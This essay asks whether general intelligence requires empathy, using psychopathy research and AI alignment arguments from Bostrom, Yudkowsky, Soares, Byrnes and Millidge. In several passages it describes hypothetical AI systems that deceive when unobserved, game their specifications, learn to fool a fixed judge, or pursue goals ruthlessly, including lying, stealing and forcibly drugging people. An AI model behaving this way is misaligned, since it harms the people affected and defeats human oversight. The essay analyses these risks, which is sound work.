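# Is Empathy Necessary for General Intelligence? What Human Psychopathy Does and Does Not Show

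## The question and its terms

Can a mind be generally intelligent without feeling anything for other minds, or does intelligence bring empathy with it? The answer matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI). If high intelligence brings concern for others, a sufficiently capable AI system will come to care about people without anyone arranging it. If it doesn't, developers have to build that concern in or find another way to keep a powerful system safe.

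Human psychopathy is an obvious example in this debate because psychopaths have a reputation for being clever and feeling nothing for anyone. Journalists like to compare AI to psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *All AIs are Psychopaths*, collects headlines that do this, including one from 2018 about Norman, "the world's first psychopath AI". She attributes their appeal to a deep-rooted fear of the amoral calculator, a being that reasons well about its own ends and has no moral feelings to restrain it.

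Three claims are easy to confuse: that intelligence without empathy is possible, that AI will lack empathy by default, and that a mind without empathy is dangerous. One clever psychopath would be enough to prove the first claim. But we could not infer from his existence what AI developers are likely to build, and whether he is dangerous depends on his goals and how he pursues them.

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and plan well across many kinds of task. In humans, IQ is a partial measure of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote much of the early theory of AI risk, similarly takes intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are.

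Bostrom distinguishes intelligence in this sense from "rationality", which some philosophers use in a richer sense. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replies that he may be, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, a callous person who sees no reason against hurting others has perhaps failed at reasoning in some deep sense, but he can still be very good at getting what he wants, and that ability is what worries people about AI.

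### Three kinds of empathy

Suppose a man reads the death notices in a local paper and calls on a widow ten days after the funeral. He notices that her husband's coat is still on its hook, and that she changes the subject whenever money comes up. He correctly concludes that she is lonely and frightened and badly wants to hear that her husband left things in order. He tells her that her husband did, then sells her a worthless bond, feeling nothing as he does it.

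The swindler has plenty of cognitive empathy, which is working out what another being thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. He lacks affective empathy, which is feeling something like what another being feels because they feel it; if he had it, he would have felt some of his victim's grief. He also lacks empathic concern, which is being moved to help another being, or to avoid harming them, for their sake; if he had it, he would not have sold her the bond.

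*The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* reports that the psychologist Paul Bloom calls cognitive empathy "morally neutral" because good people share it with "successful con men, seducers, and torturers".

Affective empathy and concern can also occur without each other. A neighbour might feel the widow's grief so sharply that she cuts her visit short. Psychologists call this personal distress, and *Empathy and psychopathology in children and adolescents* contrasts it with sympathy, in which a person wants to relieve the other's discomfort rather than her own. A bereavement counsellor with twenty years in the job might feel very little in the room and still work hard on the widow's behalf. Autistic people on average have roughly the reverse of the swindler's profile, with low cognitive empathy but intact or even elevated affective empathy, according to *Moral foundations in autistic people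 and people with systemizing minds*. Social situations may therefore confuse them, while their concern for others is often undiminished.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* notes that the psychologist Daniel Batson counted eight definitions of empathy in current use. Some authors also include concern for others in affective empathy. So a finding that some group "lacks empathy" means little unless we know which kind the researchers measured.

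General intelligence almost by definition includes some cognitive empathy, at least for a mind that has to deal with humans. Predicting people is part of predicting the world, and a mind that could not do it at all would fail at bargaining, teaching, and most other tasks that involve people. The dispute is mainly about whether general intelligence also requires affective empathy and concern.

### Psychopathy and how clinicians measure it

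Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, often together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the classic account in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which described hospital patients who seemed confident, sociable and mentally well but whose lives were a mess. He listed 16 criteria for recognising them. Noba's teaching module *Psychopathy* sorts these into signs of apparent good health (charm, intelligence, an absence of nerves), signs of deviant behaviour (irresponsibility, failure to plan) and signs of emotional poverty (no remorse, deceptiveness, an inability to love). Cleckley did not think such people were cruel or violent by nature. Most of the harm they did was non-physical and came from impulsive selfishness, and a few of his cases had careers as doctors, professors or businessmen.

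Cleckley made good intelligence one of his criteria for psychopathy, so his patients are not evidence that psychopaths tend to be intelligent. They can still show that psychopathy and good intelligence sometimes occur together, because that requires only real cases, however they were found.

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare described a colder figure than Cleckley's drifting patient. *Psychopathy and the DSM* (Crego, 2014) quotes a 1993 passage in which Hare calls psychopaths "social predators who charm, manipulate, and ruthlessly plow their way through life". In his account, they have no conscience or feeling for others and take what they want.

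Hare also devised the usual research measure, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A rater studies a person's records, normally interviews the person as well, and scores 20 items at 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (definitely present), for a total between 0 and 40. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* lists the four groups that contain 18 of the items and make up the two broad sides of the scale.

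| Side | Group | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal-affective (Factor 1) | Interpersonal | Glib charm; an inflated sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation |
| Interpersonal-affective (Factor 1) | Affective | No remorse or guilt; shallow emotion; callousness and lack of empathy; refusal to accept responsibility for one's actions |
| Lifestyle-antisocial (Factor 2) | Lifestyle | Craving for stimulation; living off others; no realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
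| Lifestyle-antisocial (Factor 2) | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; many types of crime |

The other two items, promiscuity and many short marriages, count towards the total but belong to none of the groups. Unlike Cleckley's criteria, the list has no item for intelligence.

The two sides correlate at about 0.5, according to Noba, so they share only about a quarter of their variance. High scores on the interpersonal-affective side go with narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression, while high scores on the other side go with impulsiveness, substance problems and angry, reactive aggression. Some people have high scores on the first side and only mildly elevated scores on the second. Nerantzi calls them subclinical psychopaths, who lack remorse and use people but can plan, hold down white-collar jobs and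 stay out of prison. These are the psychopaths she compares with AI.

Hare's manual recommends a score of 30 for a diagnosis. Scandinavian researchers have often used 25, as *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* explains, and others use a similar figure when they rate from files without an interview. Among the young violent offenders in the study that lists the four groups, 15.2% counted as psychopaths at a cut-off of 25 but only 4.2% at 30. Research summarised in *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* indicates that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so there is no obvious natural cut-off.

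For the question about empathy, the way the scale is scored is a bigger problem than the choice of cut-off. Only one of the 20 items mentions empathy, and it is worth at most two of the 40 points. The four affective items together are worth at most eight. In principle, a person could score zero on all four and still pass the threshold of 30 with the remaining 32 points. Few real people will have scores like that, since the two sides of the scale correlate, but the total score is still a poor measure of missing empathy.

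The triarchic model, a newer account that Noba describes, divides psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition, and places deficient empathy under meanness. Under this model too, someone very bold and very disinhibited would qualify for the diagnosis without being especially mean. A researcher who wants to study minds without empathy therefore has to look at the affective items separately or, better, test empathy directly.

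Psychopathy is also different from antisocial personality disorder, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The American Psychiatric Association defines mental disorders in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), whose first two editions followed Cleckley's description. The third edition replaced that description with antisocial personality disorder because the Association wanted criteria that clinicians could apply reliably. The new diagnosis rests mostly on conduct: fighting, lying, stealing and truancy in childhood, then law-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adult life.

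Lack of empathy is not among the DSM-IV criteria for antisocial personality disorder. *The 'antisocial' person* points out that it is among the criteria for the corresponding diagnosis, dissocial personality disorder, in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. Hare and Neumann (2009) report that most people with psychopathy meet the DSM criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but that the reverse is not true. A study of people with the antisocial diagnosis will therefore include many who were diagnosed for their behaviour and may have ordinary empathy.

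"Sociopath" is an even looser term. Cleckley used it as a synonym for "psychopath", and many people use it for anyone with antisocial personality disorder. *Is it sociopathy or psychopathy?*, from Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, says that sociopathy has no agreed definition and no valid method of assessment, so no research finding can be about sociopaths as such.

### Four senses of "necessary"

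Someone who claims that intelligence needs empathy might mean any of four things, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

The claim might be about meaning, so that a mind without empathy does not count as "intelligent" by definition. Laboratory results are irrelevant to this version of the claim. A counterexample would be a coherent description of a mind that cares about nobody but that competent speakers would call intelligent, and the swindler seems to have such a mind. A defender can always narrow the definition to exclude him. But then we need another word for what the swindler is good at, and the worry about AI applies equally to those abilities.

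Empathy might also be an unavoidable by-product of the way capable minds are built. On this view, the machinery for understanding others, or for learning at all, produces empathy without anyone intending it. One capable mind without empathy would refute the claim, as long as the empathy was missing and not just weak. Psychopaths are therefore offered as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because a case of it exists. A defender may fairly answer that psychopathy results when the normal process goes wrong, but this weakens the claim from "unavoidable" to "usual". Testing the weaker claim would require counting many minds built in many ways. Even a very large sample of humans would not be enough, because humans are all built in more or less the same way.

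A developmental version of the claim holds that a mind needs empathy while it is growing, even if it could manage without it later. Children learn language and much else from other people, and a child with no feeling for others might never learn enough to develop general intelligence. Adults who lost their empathy through brain injury can't settle whether this version is true, because they had empathy as children. Evidence against it has to come from people who lacked empathy early in life and still grew up intelligent.

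Noba describes children aged 6 to 13 whom clinics assessed for psychopathic traits. Those high in both callousness and conduct problems showed average or above-average intelligence, while those with conduct problems alone were below average. This is hard to reconcile with a strong developmental claim but does not disprove it, because parents and teachers supplied the ratings, a low rating for empathy does not mean a complete absence of it, and a six-year-old's score does not show what the child felt at six months.

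The last possibility is that a mind can exist and develop without empathy but will not perform well. An IQ score cannot settle this, because the alleged failures would show up in careers, friendships and long-term plans. We need evidence of how people without empathy do at real tasks over time, and it is difficult to find people who lack only empathy. Nerantzi retells the story of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After a brain tumour and surgery, Elliot could barely choose a date for a doctor's appointment. But he had also become emotionally numb in general, so his troubles may have had nothing to do with empathy in particular.

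Cleckley's patients were impulsive as well as callous, and impulsivity alone could explain why they made a mess of their lives. The best test would be people who are callous but not impulsive. One brilliant person of this kind would refute only the claim that callous people cannot do well. Testing the weaker claim, that they do worse on average, would require comparing groups.

### The orthogonality thesis

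The standard form of the view that intelligence and caring are separate is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "orthogonal" refers to the axes of a graph, along which two quantities can vary independently. For example, an AI system could be highly intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

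The orthogonality thesis applies to empathic concern, because caring about others for their own sake is a final goal, but it applies less to affective empathy, which is a feeling. The thesis is also a claim about logical possibility, so read strictly, it conflicts only with the idea that concern is part of what intelligence means. It could be true even if every mind that anyone could actually build had some concern for others. In the same paper, Bostrom also makes a practical claim, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis does not imply this claim, so it needs its own support.

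## The case that intelligence does not bring empathy with it

Bostrom's thesis is only about what is logically possible, but psychopaths seem to be real examples of clever people who don't care about anyone. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give future AI systems good motives, made this argument in the comments on his essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to want what its developers intend.) A reader had objected that the only general intelligences we know of, humans, are deeply social, so it was odd to treat callousness as the natural state of a smart mind. Byrnes answered that about 1% of humans are "pretty sociopathic" and that such people are quite capable of difficult feats.

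### The argument from psychopathy

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Some people reason and plan normally while lacking affective empathy.
2. Whatever exists without a feature does not require that feature.
3. So general intelligence does not require affective empathy.

Popular versions usually carry on, without further argument, to two more claims:

4. AI will lack empathy by default.
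5. An AI without empathy would be dangerous.

Step 1 is a factual claim. It is true only if some people completely lack affective empathy, rather than having little of it, and still plan as well as anyone else. A high PCL-R score establishes neither condition, because most of its points are given for things unrelated to empathy and some are given for poor planning. Whether such people exist has to be settled by the research on psychopaths' intelligence and empathy.

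Step 2 is open to dispute because a thing can exist without something that was needed to produce it, as a stone arch stands without the wooden frame used to build it. Similarly, a callous adult who reasons well does not settle whether empathy is needed for intelligence to develop. Other people also fed him, talked to him and sent him to school, many of them because they cared about him. His case does not rule out the possibility that a population made up entirely of psychopaths might never have produced anyone clever. This matters less for an AI system that learns from human writing, since it too starts with what empathetic people have produced.

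The conclusion in step 3 follows, but it covers only affective empathy. To extend it to empathic concern, we need examples of people who also lack that concern.

Human psychopathy doesn't support step 4, the claim that AI will lack empathy by default, and if anything it counts against it. On Byrnes's figure, 99% of the general intelligences we know of are not sociopaths, so someone reasoning only from humans should expect the next mind to have some empathy too. Anyone who believes step 4 has to argue for it from how developers build AI systems.

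Step 5 also needs premises about goals and power. A chess program has no empathy for its opponent but is harmless, because its only goal is to win at chess and it can only move pieces. A mind without empathy is dangerous if its goals conflict with people's, it has the power to achieve them, and it has no other reason to hold back.

### One planner, two characters

A toy example shows what people mean when they say that intelligence and caring are separate. A planner lists its options, predicts the outcome of each, and scores each one as the planner's gain plus *w* times the other party's gain, where *w* is how much the planner cares about the other party. It can deal fairly, which gives the planner 5 and the other party 3, or commit fraud, which gives the planner 8 and the other party −10.

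| *w* | Fair deal (5 + 3*w*) | Fraud (8 − 10*w*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Fraud |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7 | Fraud |
| 3/13 (about 0.23) | 5.69 | 5.69 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | Fair deal |

The planner's choice switches at *w* = 3/13, where 5 + 3*w* = 8 − 10*w*. At every value of *w*, the planner considers the same options, makes the same predictions and picks the one with the highest score. A better search would find cleverer frauds at *w* = 0 and better bargains for both sides at *w* = 0.5. A negative *w* would make the planner sadistic, willing to defraud people even at a small loss to itself.

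The planner needs cognitive empathy at every setting, since it can't defraud someone without predicting what that person will believe. The settings differ only in whether the planner gives the victim's loss any weight.

Now suppose the fraud has a probability *p* of being exposed, and exposure lowers the planner's payoff by 20. Fraud is then worth 8 − 20*p* to a planner with *w* = 0, which is less than the 5 it gets from dealing fairly if *p* is above 0.15. So a planner that cares about nobody will deal fairly whenever the risk of exposure is above 15%. Someone who watched it only under those conditions could not tell it apart from the planner with *w* = 0.5, but the two would behave differently if the risk fell below 15%.

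The example shows that the idea of a clever, callous mind is coherent, but it is not evidence about real minds. It assumes that caring is a separate number, *w*, that can take any value, which proponents of the rival views deny. Nobody sets *w* directly in a human brain or a large neural network. If learning to predict people tends to raise *w*, or if minds with *w* = 0 plan badly, intelligence and caring may be hard to separate in practice.

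### Why humans evolved to feel for each other

Even if a planner can do without affective empathy, humans have it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that it grew out of the way our ancestors predicted each other. A brain is too complicated for a human to figure out from scratch, as one might a car. But every human has a brain of his own, and can predict someone else by making it behave like theirs. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy", and it is one method of cognitive empathy.

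Feeling what the other person feels, which he calls "sympathy", is an addition. It may have started with parents and siblings. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many situations, including ones for which she has no more specific instinct. A more abstract desire that one's relatives get what they want might have worked too, but the brain would have needed a way to represent "wanting". The machinery for mirroring already existed, so natural selection favored sympathy, which required a smaller change. The same tendency then helped people keep allies, because someone who hurts when his friends hurt will avoid making them angry.

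On this account, an AI system does not need the trick, because it could run a separate model of a person, built quite differently from itself, and keep the results apart from its own states. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it still depended on people, it would study them as machines with buttons to press, and it might display a smile if that got it more paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't even hate people, because humans hate each other as fellow minds, and the maximizer would see a person more as we see a saw.

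The essay opens with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, but its argument depends only on the claim that predicting a feeling and sharing it are separate steps. That claim is plainly right for a program whose designer decides how it represents itself and other people. It is less obvious for a neural network, where training determines those representations and might arrive at the same shortcut that natural selection did.

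Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, addressed a version of this worry in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). His opponents suggest that a young mind that grows up among other agents and is rewarded for playing nicely may commonly come to value kindness for its own sake. They also cite psychopaths, arguing that if callousness were an advantage, natural selection should have spread it through the whole population by now, and it hasn't. In their view, people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so really caring may be the better strategy.

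Soares replies that kindness was only one way for our ancestors to earn trust. An agent could also build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies. Even if an AI adopted some of its partners' goals, its behavior would depend heavily on how fully it adopted them, how long its patience lasted and what it counted as cheating. If those details differed from the human case, the AI might turn on its partners in circumstances where no human would.

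Soares also thinks that human empathy probably depends on a quirk of how our minds are built. We seem to model other people with the same machinery we use to model ourselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might spread pain's functions across many parts, and then modeling someone else's suffering would have no pain response to trigger. He adds that this does not prove that AIs will lack empathy.

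Finally, he argues that an AI examining its own motives might notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera. A human philosopher who found the same inconsistency in himself might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI could just as well decide to stop being kind.

These are good reasons to doubt that kindness is guaranteed. Soares goes further. He says he sees little hope in the opposing view, and the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, *Its Favorite Things*, claims that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". The existence of many possible minds without kindness doesn't establish this, because developers train for particular results rather than drawing minds at random. Kindness may be a small target that small errors in training will miss, but then the important question is how well developers can aim, and we can learn little about that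 from the history of human evolution.

### Social instincts as parts of a reward function

Byrnes adds a mechanism to the evolutionary account. He thinks the brain works largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever leads to reward. An inborn reward function determines what is good or bad, with dozens of entries such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good." Social instincts, the inborn drives that make humans care about others' feelings and approval, are also part of this function. He hypothesizes that several of them come from a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, but admits that the details of how these drives work are not yet settled.

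Two of the drives matter most. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend is thinking about *you*. You feel good if your friend Zoe is pleased with you and bad if she is annoyed with you. Eventually you also feel this way when Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes that this happens thousands of times a day and accounts for much of human pride and norm-following. For example, someone saving up for a car already feels proud of his plan, so he isn't just putting up with discomfort now for the sake of a reward in three months.

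Suppose that a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices the robot following the rules. Because the owner can reward only what he sees, Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be *noticed* following the rules rather than a desire to follow them, which leaves room for deceit. In humans, he argues, the reward function responds to the person's own thoughts, so even considering a theft that nobody would discover can feel shameful.

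In this account, human sociopaths are people in whom both rewards are very weak. Many still seek power, which Byrnes attributes to a separate drive for dominance. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

The reader who had objected to Byrnes's starting point also argued that a really dangerous AI would have to deceive people, negotiate with them and understand how they feel. In humans these skills are bound up with empathy and moral awareness, so the reader asked why we should assume they can be separated. Byrnes pointed to sociopaths, and added that ordinary people switch off their compassion all the time. People lock prison doors because they understand that the prisoners want to get out, and torturers rely on their victims' feelings. He took this as evidence for a "Bolt-On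 Theory" of compassion over a "Deeply Entwined Theory".

The jailer's case is arguably better evidence than the cases of psychopaths, because it doesn't depend on a disputed diagnosis. It shows that a person can understand someone's feelings in detail at a moment when he has no compassion for them. But the jailer had a childhood and probably loves his family, so his case doesn't show whether a mind that had never cared about anyone could acquire such understanding.

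Another reader suggested that something like Approval Reward might emerge by itself. In a world too complicated to predict, "do what my community would approve of" is a sensible rule, and a smart enough agent might arrive at it from pure self-interest. Byrnes compared this with the rule of wearing boots in the snow. He used to follow it without thinking. Now that he understands the reason for it, he sometimes goes out without boots, and does better than if he always wore them. A selfish agent would likewise follow the approval rule in general but drop it whenever breaking it served the agent better. The planner at *w* = 0 does this, dealing fairly until the risk of exposure falls below 15%.

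Byrnes does not think that sympathy alone would make an AI safe either. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he argues that an AI with only Sympathy Reward would ruthlessly maximize pleasure, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Raising *w* would make this worse, because the system would be using the wrong measure of the other party's gain. He thinks humans avoid this largely because Approval Reward also makes them take pride in respecting what others want. An AI's sympathy might also cover the wrong things, so that it cared as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, or wasted its efforts on the welfare of teddy bears.

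He is also unsure that approval would keep working on an AI far more powerful than the people around it. When he asks himself why he is honest, he notices that he pictures getting caught whenever he is tempted to lie. If fear of getting caught were the only reason to be honest, an AI that could not get caught would have no reason to be. On reflection, he decides that pride in being honest matters more to him than this fear, and that such a motive could survive a large imbalance of power. But he thinks it arises only under certain conditions.

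So Byrnes rejects two simple versions of step 5. He thinks an AI with empathy can still be dangerous, and a ruthless one can be harmless if its job is narrow enough.

### Planning or imitation

The most detailed argument for step 4 is also by Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, will lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody invents a technique to prevent this. He grants that this prediction is strange and specific, and that it needs a positive argument.

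Byrnes starts with what such a system could do without human help, such as found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. Nobody does such things by acting at random, so there must be some explanation of how the system finds the rare sequences of actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two possible explanations.

One is consequentialist planning, which means searching for the actions that best bring about a desired outcome. Reinforcement learning tends to produce this, and other AI methods do it directly. Byrnes considers it ruthless by default, because these methods are meant to maximize an objective by any available means. He cites the experience of people who built such systems before language models dominated the field, and a 2020 post by the AI company DeepMind on "specification gaming", where a system satisfies its objective as literally stated but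 in a way its designers never wanted. Maximizing a mild objective makes it harsh. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, which could include drugging the human by force.

The other explanation is imitation learning, or learning to act by predicting what a human would do or say. Byrnes thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get nearly all their abilities this way, during initial training on huge amounts of human text. They are not ruthless by default, because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

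Byrnes thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence. Our brains have the same basic design as those of people in Pleistocene Africa. Since then humans have invented language, science and industry, with nobody to copy them from. In his view humanity did this by consequentialist planning, and a superintelligence would have to do the same. So either language models keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI overtakes them, or developers rebuild them around planning. He expects the former, but in both cases the most capable systems will be planners, and planners are ruthless unless someone designs them not to be. He also thinks somebody will eventually build AI that can invent things independently, because the commercial rewards are so large.

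Byrnes agrees that humans are the exception, since they plan and yet mostly aren't ruthless, and he credits their social instincts. AI developers might find a way to build in something similar, and he works on this himself. He says only that a solution "probably exists", because human kindness might also depend on having a human body and growing up in a human community, which developers can't easily give an AI.

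"Ruthless by default" is therefore a claim about what goes into the score. The planner in the example searches just as hard at *w* = 0.5 as at *w* = 0. Byrnes argues that in a powerful learning system nobody knows how to set *w*, or how to define the other party's gain so that a hard search won't find a loophole. He may well be right about what people know today, but his prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and it could fail because someone solves the problem first.

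### Objections and replies

In the comments, readers disputed nearly every part of Byrnes's essay. Some doubted that planning and imitation are the only options. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he did not believe it leads to superintelligence, and he said he would probably have heard of any other promising route. A commenter named a few, such as having a model reason at great length and training it on the best results. Byrnes thought the model would learn any mistakes in that reasoning and build on them in the next round, until it produced nonsense. This is a reasonable guess about an engineering problem, and he noted that people are presumably already trying the method, which will show whether he is right.

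A more interesting objection is that even if invention needs planning, a machine could imitate the planning too. Humans invent things with their social instincts in place, so a good enough imitator of humans would copy the whole process, instincts included, and would invent things without being ruthless. If language models can't do this, the problem is that they are poor imitators, not imitation itself.

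Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left in a sealed box, with a virtual world inside, for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has built new sciences, but he thinks this would be impossible for language models as we know them. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he claims it doesn't learn how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to teach itself a subject that nobody has invented yet.

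Byrnes thinks the models could not make up for this by keeping very good notes. He asked his readers to picture a relay of clever adults who have never heard of linear algebra, each with one hour to advance the subject before handing notes to the next. He thinks they would never get anywhere, because absorbing the concepts already in the notes takes longer than an hour. A model in the box would therefore have to keep changing its own internal settings as it learned. It would also need some test of which new ideas to keep, or its errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that this test would act as an objective, and that over the simulated centuries its influence would overwhelm whatever kindness the model had picked up from human text.

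One commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character while it learned. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and an AI might likewise check its new ideas against its existing character. Byrnes asked where the training data for such updates would come from, and complained that people who work on language models tend to assume somebody will solve continual learning. He also doubted that character training would keep working. It relies on a pattern in human writing, where people who say they will be honest usually are, and the further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the pattern to hold. Developers could instead have a separate, unchanging judge grade the model's behaviour. Byrnes thought that strong training against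 a fixed judge would teach the model to fool it, while weak training would eventually fail to pull the model back. His replies to both proposals are plausible, but nobody in the exchange described a working design on which to test them.

Another objection was that selection might favour honest AIs. Humans evolved among other humans who watched them, and a commenter said that if he only pretended to care about his friends, he would fail badly in the long run. Developers can watch an AI more closely than people can watch each other, so selection against pretenders should be stronger. Byrnes replied that pretending is easy for anyone who doesn't mind doing it. We keep track of two stories whenever we discuss a television character and the actor who plays her, and he thinks that lying tires most of us emotionally, not intellectually. A smart enough schemer can also copy whatever an honest agent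 does and stop when it no longer benefits from doing so.

If that is right, why didn't natural selection make us all schemers? Byrnes suggests that evolution had no way to install an abstract goal like "have many grandchildren" in a brain, and that humans aren't good enough at long-term planning to pursue it ruthlessly anyway. He thinks neither limit would apply to a superintelligence. But if humans are too limited to profit much from ruthlessness, the careers of human psychopaths are a poor guide to how a ruthless superintelligence would do, which weakens the argument from psychopathy.

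Commenters also pointed out that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, so it is risky to rely on older findings that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation. One asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate and the models still weren't psychopathic. He replied that some results would confuse him, which he described as weaker than changing his mind. He would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement learning from a random starting point, with no human text, and it wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" feel confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still behaved well.

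## The case that modelling other minds produces empathy

Some people think that learning to predict other people also makes a mind care about them, whereas Yudkowsky and Byrnes both think that evolution had to add caring to a brain that could already predict people. The most efficient way for a brain to understand another mind may be to reuse the machinery that runs its own, and a brain that does this will react to someone else's pain partly as though it were its own. On this view, any mind that learns efficiently gets some empathy by default, and building a clever mind without it would take extra work.

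Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that human empathy for animals is an "emergent property". He said we model others with the circuit we use to model ourselves because that is the most efficient way to do it. He thinks it may therefore be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, but his argument assumes that the AI will itself be sentient, which is a guess. Patel also pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny fraction of what such an AI cared about. Sutskever granted that care for all sentient life might not be the best goal.

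He doesn't explain all human social feeling this way. He believes that evolution "baked in" our desire for other people's good opinion, but admits he has no idea how genes could specify anything so abstract. He once considered whether genes might target a fixed place in the brain, but dropped the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

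### How value could spill from one person to another

Sutskever left the mechanism vague, but Beren Millidge (2023) had already proposed one in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, calls his account "pretty speculative". He starts with the brain's world model, which compresses experience into rich internal codes as it learns to predict what the senses will deliver next. The brain's basic rewards, such as the taste of food or the absence of pain, are few and simple by comparison. The brain often has to judge how good a situation is before experiencing it, especially when planning, because the situation is only imagined. So it needs a learned reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be, even one the brain has never encountered.

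A good compression will use much the same code for "I am hurt" and "you are hurt", because the two have much in common. If the reward model has learned that the first is bad, and it treats similar codes similarly, it will predict that the second is bad too. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy", and it can arise in an agent whose basic rewards are entirely selfish. A brain could avoid the overlap by keeping two copies of every concept, one for itself and one for everyone else, but he estimates that this would take at least twice the storage and experience.

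Millidge would expect such a brain to contain mirror neurons. He thinks recognising an action whoever performs it is no stranger than recognising a cup wherever it appears in our field of view. His account is close to the perception-action model, which holds that we understand someone else's state by activating our own representation of that state. Millidge adds that this needs no special evolved ability. Byrnes considers many of the claims about mirror neurons "pretty sketchy", and even the solid ones would not establish that modelling other minds produces empathy. A neuron that responds both to my grasp and to yours shows that the brain represents the two alike, but the brain may still value them differently.

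Millidge explains the three kinds of empathy separately. He thinks cognitive empathy will emerge in any good enough world model, because tracking people's thoughts helps to predict what they will do. He traces empathic concern to spillover in the reward model, which he places in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small midbrain region that releases dopamine, and in the nearby basal ganglia. He attributes affective empathy to another learning system around the amygdala, which predicts bodily reactions such as pain and flinching. The code for someone else's injury contains many of the features that usually precede the onlooker's own pain, so this system predicts pain and the onlooker winces.

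Millidge makes an exception for AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeking agent that no real computer could run. As he describes it, AIXI can look up the value of any imagined situation directly, so it has no learned reward model that could generalise from its own situation to other people's. It would understand people perfectly and feel nothing for them, like a psychopath in a film. Millidge therefore agrees with Bostrom that intelligence without empathy is possible, and disputes only whether the minds we are likely to build will lack it.

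If he is right, empathy should come in degrees, be stronger between beings that are more alike, and appear in all mammals and birds, since their brains share this arrangement. He cites findings that people empathise more with their own group and with species more closely related to us. These findings are only weak evidence for his account, because an evolved instinct to help relatives and allies would produce a similar pattern.

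A bolder prediction is that AI systems with learned reward models will have some empathy for humans, provided they represent our experiences much as they represent their own. Millidge thinks training on human text makes this more likely, and running in a data centre without a body makes it less likely. Some researchers now deliberately train AI models to have this overlap between how they represent themselves and others. One reader worried that it might not arise naturally, because we probably empathise less with experiences far from our own, and an AI will share neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history. Millidge agreed that a lot depends on how the AI thinks of itself.

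### The mechanism in numbers

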